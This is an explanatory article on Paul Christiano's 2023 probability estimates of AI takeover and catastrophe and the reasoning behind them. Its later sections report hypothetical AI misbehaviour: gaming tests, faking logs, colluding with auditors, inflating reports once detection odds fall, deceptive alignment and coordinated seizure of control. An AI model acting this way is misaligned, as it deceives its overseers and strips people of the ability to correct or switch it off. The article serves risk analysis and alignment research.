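# Paul Christiano's 2023 estimate of AI catastrophe: 22 percent takeover, 46 percent in all

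## Paul Christiano and the question his estimate answers

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 percent. He also gave a 20 percent chance that most people would die and a 46 percent chance of an irreversibly bad future of any kind, both within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete.

The figures come from a short post that Christiano published online on 27 April. It is mostly definitions, caveats and percentages, with almost no argument for the percentages. Anyone who sees "22 percent" or "46 percent" without context can easily attach it to the wrong outcome. Christiano wrote the post because people had already made that mistake with other numbers of his.

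### Christiano's career

Christiano studied mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and finished a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017. From 2017 to 2021 he worked at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and ran its alignment team for language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

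His best-known work from those years is on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method. People pick the better output from each of many pairs produced by a model. A second model learns from those choices to score outputs by how likely people are to prefer them. Training then adjusts the original model so that its outputs score higher.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, says in its profile *Paul Christiano* that he led the research for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The podcast host Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits him in one place with inventing RLHF and in another with helping to invent it. The 2017 paper has six authors, so the second description is more accurate.

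Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to do more theoretical work and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley. ARC also had a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team checked whether the model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, and concluded that the versions it tested did not seem capable of this. The team became a separate nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. Christiano was running ARC when he published his estimate, about two years after he left OpenAI and before he worked for the government.

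His government job began on 16 April 2024, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, which named him the institute's head of AI safety. The institute was part of NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce, and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities that matter to national security.

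Press accounts conflict on whether he has since left. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his government work in the past tense. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a story from the technology site TechCrunch, said he was still advising the government. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement and Christiano's own website support TechCrunch's account. When the foundation announced in September 2026 that he was joining its board, it wrote that he "is" a senior technical advisor at CAISI. It added that in that role he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which also suggests he had not left. Christiano's website lists the advisory post as current and his time as CAISI's technical lead as past.

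So he stopped leading the technical work and stayed on as an advisor one day a week. He probably made this change before August 2026, when he returned to ARC as executive director, because MATS's *Paul Christiano*, an undated biography from a training program for alignment researchers, describes him as a CAISI advisor and lists ARC as a former job.

Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices at both organizations. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board, not a member as Axios reported. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In a footnote, he estimated that risk over the next one and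 three years. These estimates cover different periods from the 2023 figures and do not directly replace them.

### Why he wrote the post

People often asked Christiano for the probability of "a really bad outcome from AI". He opened the post by saying that this question has many versions and that his answers to them differ. He had given a few numbers on a podcast, including 10 to 20 percent for one outcome and even odds for another, and some people had misinterpreted them. In a comment under the post, he explained that he wrote it largely to avoid that confusion.

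Much of the confusion comes from the slang term "p(doom)", which people who follow AI risk use when they ask each other for their estimates. In mathematics, p( ) means the probability of whatever is in the brackets. The notation looks exact, but "doom" has no agreed meaning. One person may be thinking of human extinction by 2050, another of any permanent loss of human control, however far off. Christiano's post contains at least three numbers that someone could reasonably report as his p(doom): 22, 20 and 46 percent.

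Even readers who knew the subject well had misjudged Christiano's estimate. One of them, who put the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 80 to 90 percent, replied that they had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20 percent than to 50, so the two disagreed much less than that reader had supposed.

### Dying, losing control and other bad futures

Christiano addressed this by separating several outcomes that people group together as "doom", starting with the difference between dying and having a bad future. Researchers use "extinction risk" for the chance that humanity dies out, and "existential risk" for the chance that humanity permanently ruins its prospects, whether or not it survives. If a dictator acquired AI police and soldiers that never tired or changed sides, no revolt could succeed again. Nearly everyone might survive, but the future would be permanently bad, so this outcome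 would count toward Christiano's 46 percent but not his 20 percent.

Christiano described the 46 percent outcome as one in which humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future", or, more briefly, an *irreversibly bad future*. When a reader complained that the word "dying" was vague, he answered that he had meant more than half of all people being killed, which would be a catastrophe of unprecedented scale but still some way short of extinction.

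An AI takeover, as Christiano defines it, is a kind of bad future in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping humans. For example, AI systems that run the factories, banks and armies might one day stop taking instructions. If they left people in their towns, fed and healthy, but nobody could vote the systems out or switch them off, that would be a takeover in which no one died. The dictator's regime is not a takeover in this sense, because a human being still rules it. A world governed by AI systems that cared about people and shared their values would not count either. Christiano allowed that a takeover "may not even be an objectively terrible future", but he still expected it to be pretty bad on average, because humanity would have given up control over its destiny.

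The remaining distinction is between dying from AI and dying soon after its arrival from something else. Powerful AI, which the post defines as AI that can make human labor obsolete, would probably speed up research of every kind, including weapons research. For example, AI systems might all do exactly what their owners ask, but five years later two countries might fight a war that kills most people, using weapons that would otherwise have taken a century to invent. Christiano would not describe this as dying "from AI". But the deaths would still come soon in calendar time, and he was not sure that most people would find the distinction comforting, so he included such deaths in the 20 percent.

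He did not keep to that distinction perfectly. His entry for mass death without a takeover covers deaths that are "a direct consequence of building AI" as well as deaths during the period of rapid change afterwards. This makes little difference to reading the figures, since the entry includes every case in which most people die within the ten years and AI systems have not taken over. These deaths, together with outcomes like the permanent dictatorship, can be called *non-takeover harms*, the part of the 46 percent that involves no AI takeover.

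### Where alignment comes in

In the cases of the dictator and the war, people cause the harm using AI systems that obey them. A takeover requires AI systems to do something their developers never wanted, which is a failure of alignment. Such failures can be small, as when a programmer asks an AI system to fix some code so that it passes its tests, and the system edits the tests instead. The code then passes, as the programmer literally asked, but it is still broken. Patel, summarizing his conversation with Christiano, describes the goal of alignment as an AI that "does what we ask the way we mean it".

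RLHF illustrates how a larger failure could happen. The score in RLHF stands in for what people want, and training strengthens whatever raises the score. That is usually a better answer, but sometimes it is one that only looks better to a person in a hurry. A model might therefore learn to pursue high scores for their own sake, even against its developers' wishes, a tendency known as reward-seeking. This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but it would be far more dangerous in a superintelligence, an AI much better than humans at almost everything, because people might be unable to notice the problem or regain control.

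Alignment is also the part of the estimate where Christiano has the most expertise. He wrote that only his 15 percent guess was really related to his day job. That figure, part of the 22 percent, is for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, rather than by systems that other AI builds later. On the rest he described himself as "just a person who's thought about it a bit in passing", and he did not recommend deferring to him even on the 15 percent. His career seems to be a reason to pay attention to the takeover figures, but much less of a reason to trust his numbers for war or dictatorship.

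### What sort of number this is

Christiano's 22 percent is a subjective probability, which measures how strongly a person believes something, from 0 percent for certainly false to 100 percent for certainly true. Other probabilities are frequencies. A life insurer, for example, can look up how many 60-year-olds died last year and use that rate for the next year. The 22 percent can't be calculated this way because there are no past cases of powerful AI to count.

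A common way to give such a number a definite meaning is to treat it as a betting price. Someone who thinks an event has a 22 percent probability should regard 22 dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the event happens. Two people can look at the same evidence and settle on different prices without either miscalculating. We can check a weather forecaster's probabilities by seeing whether it rained on about a fifth of the days given a 20 percent chance, but we can't check a takeover estimate this way because the takeover would happen at most once.

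Christiano claimed very little precision for his numbers. He wrote that they were meant to communicate his beliefs and did not come from a calibrated model. He also said that he gave different numbers on different days, usually without having learned anything new. He might say 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. In his 2026 statement he gave much the same warning about his newer figures, calling them "a way of stating my subjective beliefs". A difference of a few points between two of his estimates is therefore weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

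Many arguments about p(doom) also depend on conditional probability, the probability of one thing assuming that something else is true. A house may have a tiny chance of flooding this year but a much higher chance if the dam upstream breaks, and both numbers can be correct.

Christiano's estimate of the chance of AI takeover also depends on whether people try to prevent it. In the discussion under the post, he put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at about 50 percent if nobody made any effort to avoid one. His 15 percent estimate for that outcome takes prevention efforts into account. When a reader asked about this, he replied that the post's figures were "all-things-considered estimates", which already include the fact that people will do their best to prevent the outcome. People who quote him at 50 percent and at 15 percent may therefore be reporting the same view.

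But Christiano thought the condition "no effort" was so ambiguous that it was "not totally clear" what the 50 percent meant. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to fix AI products that misbehave, and he found it hard to say where such voluntary measures end and a policy effort begins.

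## The 2023 figures: how they add up and what they assume

Christiano built the post around three headline figures and broke each one into parts.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | **22%** |
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build does | 7% |
| **Most people die within ten years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
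| Because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| For other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| **Irreversibly bad future within ten years of powerful AI** | **46%** |
| AI takeover (same 22% as above) | 22% |
| Most people die without a takeover (same 9% as above) | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |

Each headline figure is the sum of the parts below it: 15 + 7 = 22, 11 + 9 = 20, and 22 + 9 + 15 = 46. The headline figures overlap, because a takeover that kills most people within ten years counts toward all three. Their total, 88, is therefore meaningless. The chance of a takeover or mass death is 22 + 20 − 11 = 31 percent, because the 11 points those two figures share should be counted only once.

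The overlaps are easier to see if we sort the same numbers into outcomes that exclude one another. Out of 100 imagined futures in which someone builds powerful AI, Christiano's figures imply roughly this:

- In 11, AI systems take over and most people die within ten years.
- In 11, AI systems take over and most people are still alive after ten years.
- In 9, most people die without a takeover.
- In 15, there is no takeover and no mass death, but humanity ruins its future in another way.
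- In 54, none of these things happens.

Of the 46 points, 24 (9 + 15) involve no takeover, and 26 (11 + 15) involve no mass death within the ten years. Scenarios in which AI systems kill everyone account for at most 11 points.

As one reader pointed out, the 11 percent covers only deaths within the ten years, so it leaves out people who die later in an AI-run world. The table therefore implies that at least half of takeovers eventually kill most people.

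The 9 percent is also defined inconsistently. Christiano called it "additional extinction probability" in the breakdown of the 46 percent, but elsewhere in the post it is the chance that *most* people die, and humanity might recover from that. He conceded in a comment that he had been imprecise. He had assumed that the two probabilities were very similar when there was no takeover, and he still thought this was "kind of close to true". If humanity recovered in a third of the cases covered by the 9 percent, the 46 percent total would fall to 43.

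### The same figures as a chain

The sums show how much each outcome adds to the total, but not how dangerous each kind of failure is for a world that has avoided the others. For that we need conditional probabilities, which we get by dividing each entry by the number of futures left after excluding the other failures. Christiano didn't publish the figures in this form, but they follow from his by arithmetic.

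| Question | Futures still in play | Futures that fail here | Chance of failing here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do AI systems that humans build take over? | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| If not, does AI built by those systems take over? | 85 | 7 | about 8% |
| If there is no takeover, do most people die anyway? | 78 | 9 | about 12% |
| If most people live, does humanity ruin its future in some other way? | 69 | 15 | about 22% |

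Christiano's 15 percent for takeover by human-built systems includes "anything that happens before human cognitive labor is basically obsolete". A takeover by a new model would therefore count toward the 15 percent even if AI systems had written most of the model's code, as long as human researchers were still making useful contributions.

The 8 percent assumes that humanity has got through that period, having built very capable AI systems that haven't taken over. People might then ask those systems to design their successors, which might in turn design others, until no person could understand how the newest ones worked. The second row covers a takeover by one of these later systems. Christiano's figures make this about half as likely as a takeover by human-built systems, given that humanity has got that far.

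The third row is about whether most people die within the ten years anyway, for example in a war, in the 78 futures without any takeover. The last row is about whether humanity still does itself permanent damage in the 69 futures where neither happens.

This last chance is the highest of the four. It comes from 15 points, the same as the first row, but out of 69 rather than 100. By Christiano's numbers, a world that had avoided both takeover and mass death would still have more than a one in five chance of going irreversibly wrong.

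Multiplying the chances of getting through each step (0.85 × 0.918 × 0.885 × 0.783) gives 0.54, the same 54 percent as before. The order of the rows is only for convenience, and a war could come before a takeover. Putting other irreversible mistakes first would change their chance from 22 percent to 15 percent, but the product would still be 54 percent in any order.

The chain can also be used to estimate how much risk would remain if AI takeover were impossible. The 22 in 100 futures that would have ended in takeover would still face war, dystopia and other dangers. If those dangers were as likely there as in the other 78, the remaining risk of an irreversibly bad future would be 24/78, or about 31 percent. A perfect solution to takeover would then remove about a third of the total risk. Simply subtracting 22 from 46 gives a remaining risk of 24 percent, a reduction of about half, because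 it leaves out the chance that futures spared from takeover go wrong in other ways.

### Readers' charts and the remaining 54 percent

Several readers found the list of percentages hard to follow and drew charts of it. Young (2023) collected two of these charts in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*. The first, a flow diagram by Michael Trazzi, splits bands of probability into different kinds of takeover and later merges them, so that deaths with and without a takeover are grouped together. The second, Young's own interactive model, gives the chance of going wrong at each of several breakpoints, much like the chain above.

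Young warned that the specific flows in Trazzi's diagram were guesses. Some had to be, because Christiano never said how the 11 points of takeover deaths divide between human-built systems and later ones. Human-built systems could account for all 11, or for as few as 4 if all 7 points of later takeovers killed most people. Another reader, who made a spreadsheet with one row per percentage point, put 7 of the 11 under human-built systems and 4 under later ones, and noted that the block of 11 rows could move up or down by a row or two.

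Young also asked whether anyone disagreed with the numbers at the breakpoints. A commenter called yefreitor objected to the categories instead, writing that it was "clearly incorrect" to treat a good future and an irreversibly ruined one as the only two possibilities.

Their example was a dictatorship in which one immortal human holds all political power. This is obviously not a good future, but whether it is irreversible depends on one person's psychology over thousands of years. There is some evidence that people slowly become more agreeable with age, but nobody knows whether that would continue, or whether a human mind would stay stable for that long. If the dictator eventually softened, a very long dystopia would give way to something better, and that outcome belongs in neither category.

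I think yefreitor is right, and the point affects how to read the 54 percent. That figure is the chance that none of the listed disasters happens, not the chance that things go well. It would include a war that killed 40 percent of humanity but left the rest able to rebuild, a thousand-year tyranny that eventually collapsed, or a permanent mistake that people made in year fifteen.

yefreitor added that the difference should affect how fast people go. If a good future were certain, it would make sense to hurry toward it. If the likeliest result were a thousand years of tyranny and then another chance, it would make sense to slow down and try to improve the odds, even if the very long run looked fine in both cases.

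### When the ten years start

The ten years begin when someone builds powerful AI, so if that happens in 2030, they end in 2040. In the post, Christiano gave no date for when someone will build such AI and no probability that anyone ever will, so the most natural reading is that the figures assume that someone does.

The 46 percent covers the ten years after someone builds powerful AI, so turning it into a risk "by 2050" requires a separate forecast of when that will happen. Suppose a reader accepts the 46 percent and thinks there is an even chance of powerful AI by 2040. If the danger doesn't depend on the date, that reader would get a 23 percent chance that someone builds it by 2040 and humanity ruins its future within the following ten years. This is still not quite a forecast for 2050. If powerful AI arrived in 2045 and most people died nine years later, the deaths would be inside Christiano's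 window but after 2050.

The start of the window depends on what AI *can* do, so offices and building sites could still be full of people when someone builds powerful AI. The post defines the window in terms of "human labor", but its note on the 15 percent refers to "human cognitive labor". AI might be able to do all desk work some years before robots can do all plumbing, and Christiano didn't say whether he meant the same moment in both places.

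By Christiano's own account, the window had not opened by late 2026. He wrote that September that full automation of AI research could easily take from several months to several years. If AI can't yet replace AI researchers, it hasn't made human labor obsolete. Two months later he told Patel there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. So it is too early to check the 2023 figures against events, and the absence of a catastrophe since 2023 is very little evidence that they were too high.

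His September 2026 figures, by contrast, have dates. He put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years. Two entries in the 2023 table are also 15 percent, but neither measures this risk.

The takeover figure fits the ten-year window only approximately. The post gives no time limit for the 22 percent, and the 7 percent is for a takeover "some day further down the line". Yet Christiano counted all 22 points toward the ten-year total of 46. When a reader asked about this, he answered that almost all of the takeover probability fell within ten years of powerful AI, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the rest. If 2 of the 22 points belonged to later years, the 46 percent would be 44. Some of the 15 percent could also fall before the ten years begin, because it includes takeovers that happen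 before human cognitive labor is obsolete.

### How many people "most" means

The 20 percent is the probability that more than half of humanity is killed. Christiano added that this was fairly close to his estimate of the expected fraction of humans killed, which is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by likelihood. If there were a 20 percent chance that everyone died and an 80 percent chance that nobody did, the expected fraction would be 20 percent.

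Some catastrophes would kill 60 percent of people, which lowers the expected fraction killed, and others would kill 30 percent, which raises it without counting toward "most". Christiano seems to have thought that these effects roughly cancel out. With about eight billion people alive, an expected fraction of 20 percent comes to 1.6 billion deaths, although the death toll in any single outcome could be very different.

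### With and without efforts to prevent takeover

All the figures in the table already account for the efforts Christiano expected people to make. A driver approaching a sharp bend may have a very small chance of leaving the road only because she is going to brake, so the small chance is no reason not to brake. Similarly, if people took the 22 percent as a sign that the problem was under control and stopped working on it, the 22 percent would no longer apply.

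A reader asked Christiano how much of his optimism depended on future alignment research, including research at ARC. He replied that his predictions were "not very related" to any alignment research then under way. He thought it was unclear how hard the problem would turn out to be.

Christiano's estimate for a world without policy efforts comes from an exchange in the comments. A reader had put the chance of extinction, takeover or disempowerment at 95 percent or more if AI governance was absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano replied that he would perhaps give a 50 percent chance of takeover "with no policy effort whatsoever", compared with 22 percent given realistic efforts. He then corrected himself, saying that the 50 percent was closer to his view of takeover by *human-built* systems alone and should be compared with 15 percent.

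The correction makes the difference larger. Expected efforts lowered the risk from 50 to 22 percent in the original answer, a cut of a little more than half, and from 50 to 15 percent in the corrected one. Christiano therefore expected those efforts to prevent about 7 in 10 of the takeovers by human-built systems that would otherwise happen.

Christiano also changed the condition from no *policy* effort to no effort to avoid takeover. Under the first condition, companies could still fix misbehaving products for commercial reasons. He was "somewhat optimistic" that such fixes, together with modest concern from a firm's employees and leaders, might be enough to avoid takeover without policy intervention. This helps explain why his no-effort figure was 50 percent and not 95.

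Another reader objected that without laws or wider social change, some firms would behave responsibly and many others would not. Christiano thought it was unclear whether a mixture of cautious and incautious people would lead to a takeover. In the world he imagined, developers sell AI to police forces and militaries, which use it to enforce the law and to win wars against competitors that also have AI. He ruled out new anti-AI laws and AI developers turning into paramilitaries. His "no effort" scenario therefore still included a good deal of ordinary law enforcement and defense.

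If people went on making no effort indefinitely, and nothing else went wrong first, Christiano put the chance of an eventual takeover at "maybe more like 80-90%". If human-built systems take over in 50 futures out of 100, then later systems have to take over in 30 to 40 of the other 50 to bring the total to 80 to 90. That is a 60 to 80 percent chance, compared with about 8 percent in the chain above. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers the indefinite future and the second falls almost entirely within ten years. But the gap is large enough to suggest that he was counting on people to keep making an effort long after the first powerful systems had turned out to be safe.

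I put little weight on any of the no-effort numbers, and so did Christiano, who doubted that "no effort" was "a fully coherent counterfactual". If AI systems began to steal money or resist being switched off, people would respond. A world where nobody ever did would have to contain people very unlike real ones, and it is hard to say what else would be different about it.

The reader who gave the 95 percent figure later explained that they were also using a different condition: the chance of disaster if the measures people try turn out to be *insufficient* for the actual size of the risk. Much of the failure is already built into that condition, so a high figure is unsurprising. Part of the apparent gap between 50 and 95 percent therefore comes from the two figures answering different questions.

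Christiano still thought the gap reflected a real disagreement. He felt he had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be, while the other reader was confident it would be serious and hard to fix. He said it might be reasonable for someone with that confidence to double his takeover probabilities, which would make them 30 percent for human-built systems and 44 percent for takeover overall.

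A similar number came up again in 2026. Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* that Christiano told a lecture audience that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". That estimate assumes haste, which is easier to picture than a total lack of effort.

### How precise the figures are

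Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". A number like 46 has two significant figures, and rounding it to 50 leaves one. Half a significant figure has no standard meaning, and he was probably half joking, but one can work out what it might mean.

Rounding to one significant figure still distinguishes 20 percent from 30 percent. A coarser scale might have only two steps for every factor of ten, evenly spaced by ratio, so its highest values would be 10, 32 and 100 percent. Below, we round each of Christiano's figures to the value on this scale that is closest by ratio.

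| Figure in the post | Rounded to half a significant figure |
|---|---|
| 7%, 9%, 11% and 15% | 10% |
| 20%, 22% and 46% | 32% |

On this reading, the chance of a takeover, the chance that most people die and the chance of an irreversibly bad future are all the same. The 54 percent chance of avoiding all of them becomes 32 percent, so the rounded figures no longer add up to 100. Christiano presumably wrote 22 and 46 so that the figures would add up, and the extra digits don't mean he could tell 22 percent from 25.

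Christiano counts every takeover as an irreversibly bad future, so his 46 percent estimate for such futures cannot be lower than his 22 percent estimate for takeover, however uncertain both are. If he became more worried about takeover, both figures would rise.

His answers swing between 33 and 66 percent from day to day, which also indicates how precise the estimates are. In betting terms, that is from about two to one against to about two to one in favor, so his odds can halve or double from even for no particular reason. He didn't say which question he had in mind, but the same swing would turn the 22 percent into a range of about 12 to 36 percent, and the 46 percent into about 30 to 63 percent. One reader suggested that he report his average over many days, or the range his answers usually fall in, instead of his view on the day of writing. I think that would have been an improvement,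 since people mostly quote the numbers without the warning.

Christiano thought the numbers added little beyond quantifying his basic stance. He believed that AI takeover is a real possibility and not an exotic one, that a lot will happen in the ten years after powerful AI arrives, and that the world is better protected against extinction than against takeover or other failures.

The entries also vary in precision. Only the 15 percent for human-built systems was close to Christiano's professional work. The other three entries, of 7, 9 and 15 percent, make up 31 of the 46 points, or about two-thirds. The 46 percent total is the most alarming number in the post and depends most on guesses from outside his field.

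## Christiano's case that AI takeover is possible but not the default

In his April 2023 post, Christiano didn't explain how he reached his 22 percent takeover figure, which is the sum of 15 percent for takeover by human-built systems and 7 percent for takeover by their successors. The closest he came was in a comment under the post, where he gave three examples of things he didn't know about how hard the problem is. Any account of his reasoning therefore has to be reconstructed from his other writings, talks and interviews. In those, he describes in some detail how a takeover could happen and gives several reasons why it might not.

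### How training for good results could go wrong

Christiano's story begins with the difficulty of training AI to achieve results that can't be measured quickly. *What failure looks like* (2019) gives the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was any good.

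Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, and goals that aren't, such as preventing crime.

Institutions already pursue the wrong metrics without AI. Christiano expected the problem to grow because people would understand less and less of the work. A manager can reward an AI system for sensible choices in a factory design as long as she understands the design. After that, she can only build the factory and see what it produces. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk from two months before the post, Christiano (2023) compared this to selecting an organism by how well it does, without looking at how it makes decisions.

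A system that learns from results can score well by doing the task or by gaming the measurement. The talk gave increasingly serious examples of gaming. An AI system might flatter the person who rates it. It might write code that breaks its own tests, create false logs to hide its errors, or tamper with a server so that anyone who investigates finds nothing wrong. In the most extreme case, AI systems take power from humans, after which nobody can lower their scores.

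Christiano didn't expect systems to work through this list. When people catch an AI system tampering with a server, they give it a low score, and training pushes it away from that behavior. The system might learn never to tamper, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that people can discover and punish. Both lessons fit every case that people caught, and he thought it "very unclear" which one training would produce.

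Takeover could also happen without reward-seeking. A model could acquire some goal unrelated to its score and still behave well in training, because good behavior keeps the trainers from changing it and gets it deployed. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*. In 2019 Christiano described such systems as "influence-seeking" and pointed out that they are hard to weed out, because if people give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for getting power.

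These are arguments that bad behavior could survive training. They don't show how often it would.

### A company whose reports look good

In 2021 Christiano published a fictional account of an AI catastrophe, followed by comments on how realistic it was. In one episode, an AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to produce a great quarterly report with no revenue behind it. The owners sensibly decide that, from then on, whenever someone corrects an audit, they will score the AI system on the corrected figures and add a large penalty.

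That fix could work for years and then stop working, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI system runs a pump company and is scored on the quarterly profit it reports, in millions of dollars. It reports 10 if it runs the company honestly, but it can report 14 if it skips maintenance and hides the resulting wear on the machines. When the owners discover this, they subtract 40 from its score.

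| Chance that the owners find out | Average score for honest reports | Average score for inflated reports |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | −6 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 10 | 12 |

If the owners have a 50 percent chance of catching inflated reports, a system that cares only about its score will report honestly, and they will think they have a reliable manager. Then the business gets more complicated, the owners hand the auditing to other AI systems, and their chance of noticing a problem falls. Once it drops below 10 percent, the system can expect a higher score from inflating its reports, so it starts doing so, though its goal hasn't changed. Until then its record would look exactly like an honest system's, so the owners couldn't have told from it which one they had.

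They could raise the penalty. At a 5 percent chance of discovery, a penalty above 80 makes honesty the better strategy again. But a larger penalty also gives the system more reason to make discovery impossible, and if the chance of discovery falls to zero, no penalty will deter it.

In Christiano's 2021 story, people keep a high chance of discovering fraud for a long time by auditing the auditors, adding cameras and satellites, and penalizing any fraud they discover later. The automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and eventually people can tell whether a factory is producing widgets or weapons only by asking another AI system. In the end, the machines seize the sensors and data centers and make the records show good news permanently, while the humans are dead or powerless.

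Christiano's story is best read as an explanation of how careful people could still lose control, with details chosen to keep the mechanism simple. He didn't offer it as his forecast. He wrote that alignment was somewhat harder in the story than he expected, society was more competent, and the outcome was worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He also thought it unlikely that every system would pursue a natural extension of its training goal, as they do in the story.

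### From bad behavior to takeover

Other AI systems could expose a single dishonest pump company, and its owners could shut it down, so it wouldn't amount to an AI takeover. A takeover could happen only if people depended on AI too heavily to switch it off and many systems failed at about the same time.

Christiano thought the dependence would probably come about even if everything went well. In the world he described in his talk, AI systems write most code, make most trades, run the warehouses and data centers, do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, and would fight any war. He thought that if all of them wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed, even in his optimistic futures. The disagreement is over whether AI systems would ever want to disempower humanity.

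In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Christiano used the image of a world with ten bad employees for every human. Some work in shops and laboratories, and others take orders in the armed forces. An employer who became suspicious would have nobody else to do the work. By the time the employer was sure, the employees might have seized the means of replacing them.

In the October 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked Christiano how much this depends on countries and companies racing one another. Christiano answered that AI systems might eventually be able to stop people from turning them off, but that competition would probably make it difficult to turn them off long before then. A country at war can't shut down its robot army just because something looks odd, since the other side's robots will keep fighting.

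His argument for simultaneous failure resembles an account of how revolts start. While a takeover is impossible, any system that seizes its own computers will lose them again, so none tries. Once the systems can succeed by acting together, that reason to behave disappears for all of them at once. Each would still do better to behave if it expected the others to. But a war or a major cyberattack could weaken human control enough for a few systems to defect, and the resulting confusion would make defection look safer to the rest. People would then be left with powerful systems they couldn't get rid of. In 2019 Christiano called this the key difference between such a disaster and an ordinary accident or conflict.

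A takeover might also happen without any violence. Generals might issue an order one day and find that nothing happens. When Christiano spoke to Filan, his default picture was of a rich man whose instructions somehow never lead to anything, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to blame. Two years later he told Patel that in the median scenario where things go badly, people first lose their understanding of the world over a fair amount of time, and the failure itself could then be quite abrupt.

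The simultaneous failure seems to me the weakest part of his argument, because it requires the most capable systems to share a fault. They might if companies train them in similar ways, but Christiano offered no evidence on how similar their faults would be. He said that his conclusions were speculative and that he put the probability of these outcomes in the "tens of percent", rather than thinking them very likely.

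### What he didn't know

One of the three unknowns in his comment was whether deceptive alignment happens at all. His 2019 essay gives an argument on each side. Many goals would give a model a reason to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target, so influence-seeking might be common. On the other hand, training changes a model gradually, so the model might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for deception to improve its score.

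Christiano noted a limit to that reassurance. If a sophisticated model still represents its goal imperfectly, slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a more accurate representation would. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to avoid it.

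He also didn't know whether models that learn to answer easy questions honestly would stay honest on hard ones. People can check an AI system's answer about whether a pump leaks today, but they may have no way to check its answer about whether a new kind of reactor will be safe in thirty years. A model could learn to tell the truth or to give whatever answer a human judge would accept, and both would produce the same answers to questions that people can check. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano noted that an AI system that understands the world well already contains a model of human judgment. It could easily use that model to predict what the judge will accept.

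Christiano was fairly hopeful about catching lies, though. An interrogator can copy an AI system a million times, rewind the conversation and inspect the system's internals. He told Patel that such lie detection was more likely than not to work, unless training had selected the system for being good at lying. He gave only about a 5 percent chance of success to a more ambitious idea, in which a superintelligence reasons by rules that people can verify and still performs as well as its rivals.

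The remaining unknown was how much intellectual work AI systems would do before they could take over. People could use them to work on alignment if they spent years as useful researchers first, but this help would come too late if they became useful and dangerous at almost the same time.

### His reply to Yudkowsky

Christiano wrote most about that question in his 2022 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Christiano agreed with much of it. His first point of agreement was that powerful AI systems have "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". He also agreed that AI could go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognizable within years, possibly months.

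They disagreed about what would happen before then. Yudkowsky often described an AI system that could easily build nanotechnology and overpower humanity with it. Christiano expected AI to improve itself through research and development, as human researchers improve it, and to get better at this gradually. Before any system could overpower humanity this way, he expected somewhat weaker systems to have either killed people in "more boring ways" or radically advanced human research. He also doubted that a system could hide its abilities while it waited for its chance, because training favors systems that do impressive things.

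If Christiano is right about this, AI systems that can suggest ideas, find the flaws in them and propose repairs would speed up alignment research. He expected this to start in a small way well before AI could double the pace of AI research. People would still have to judge the results, but he argued that in almost every field it's much easier to check work than to produce it. Researchers could also experiment on alignment failures in weaker systems. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but disagreed that they can learn nothing from earlier failures.

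Relying on AI for alignment research has at least two problems. The first is that faster research also brings dangerous systems sooner. Christiano said AI would be "accelerating the timetable for both alignment and capabilities". The second is that an AI system that games its score could produce alignment research that looks convincing but is wrong. The plan therefore works only if people can tell good alignment research from bad. That may be harder than checking most work, because the worst mistakes might not show up until it is too late to fix them.

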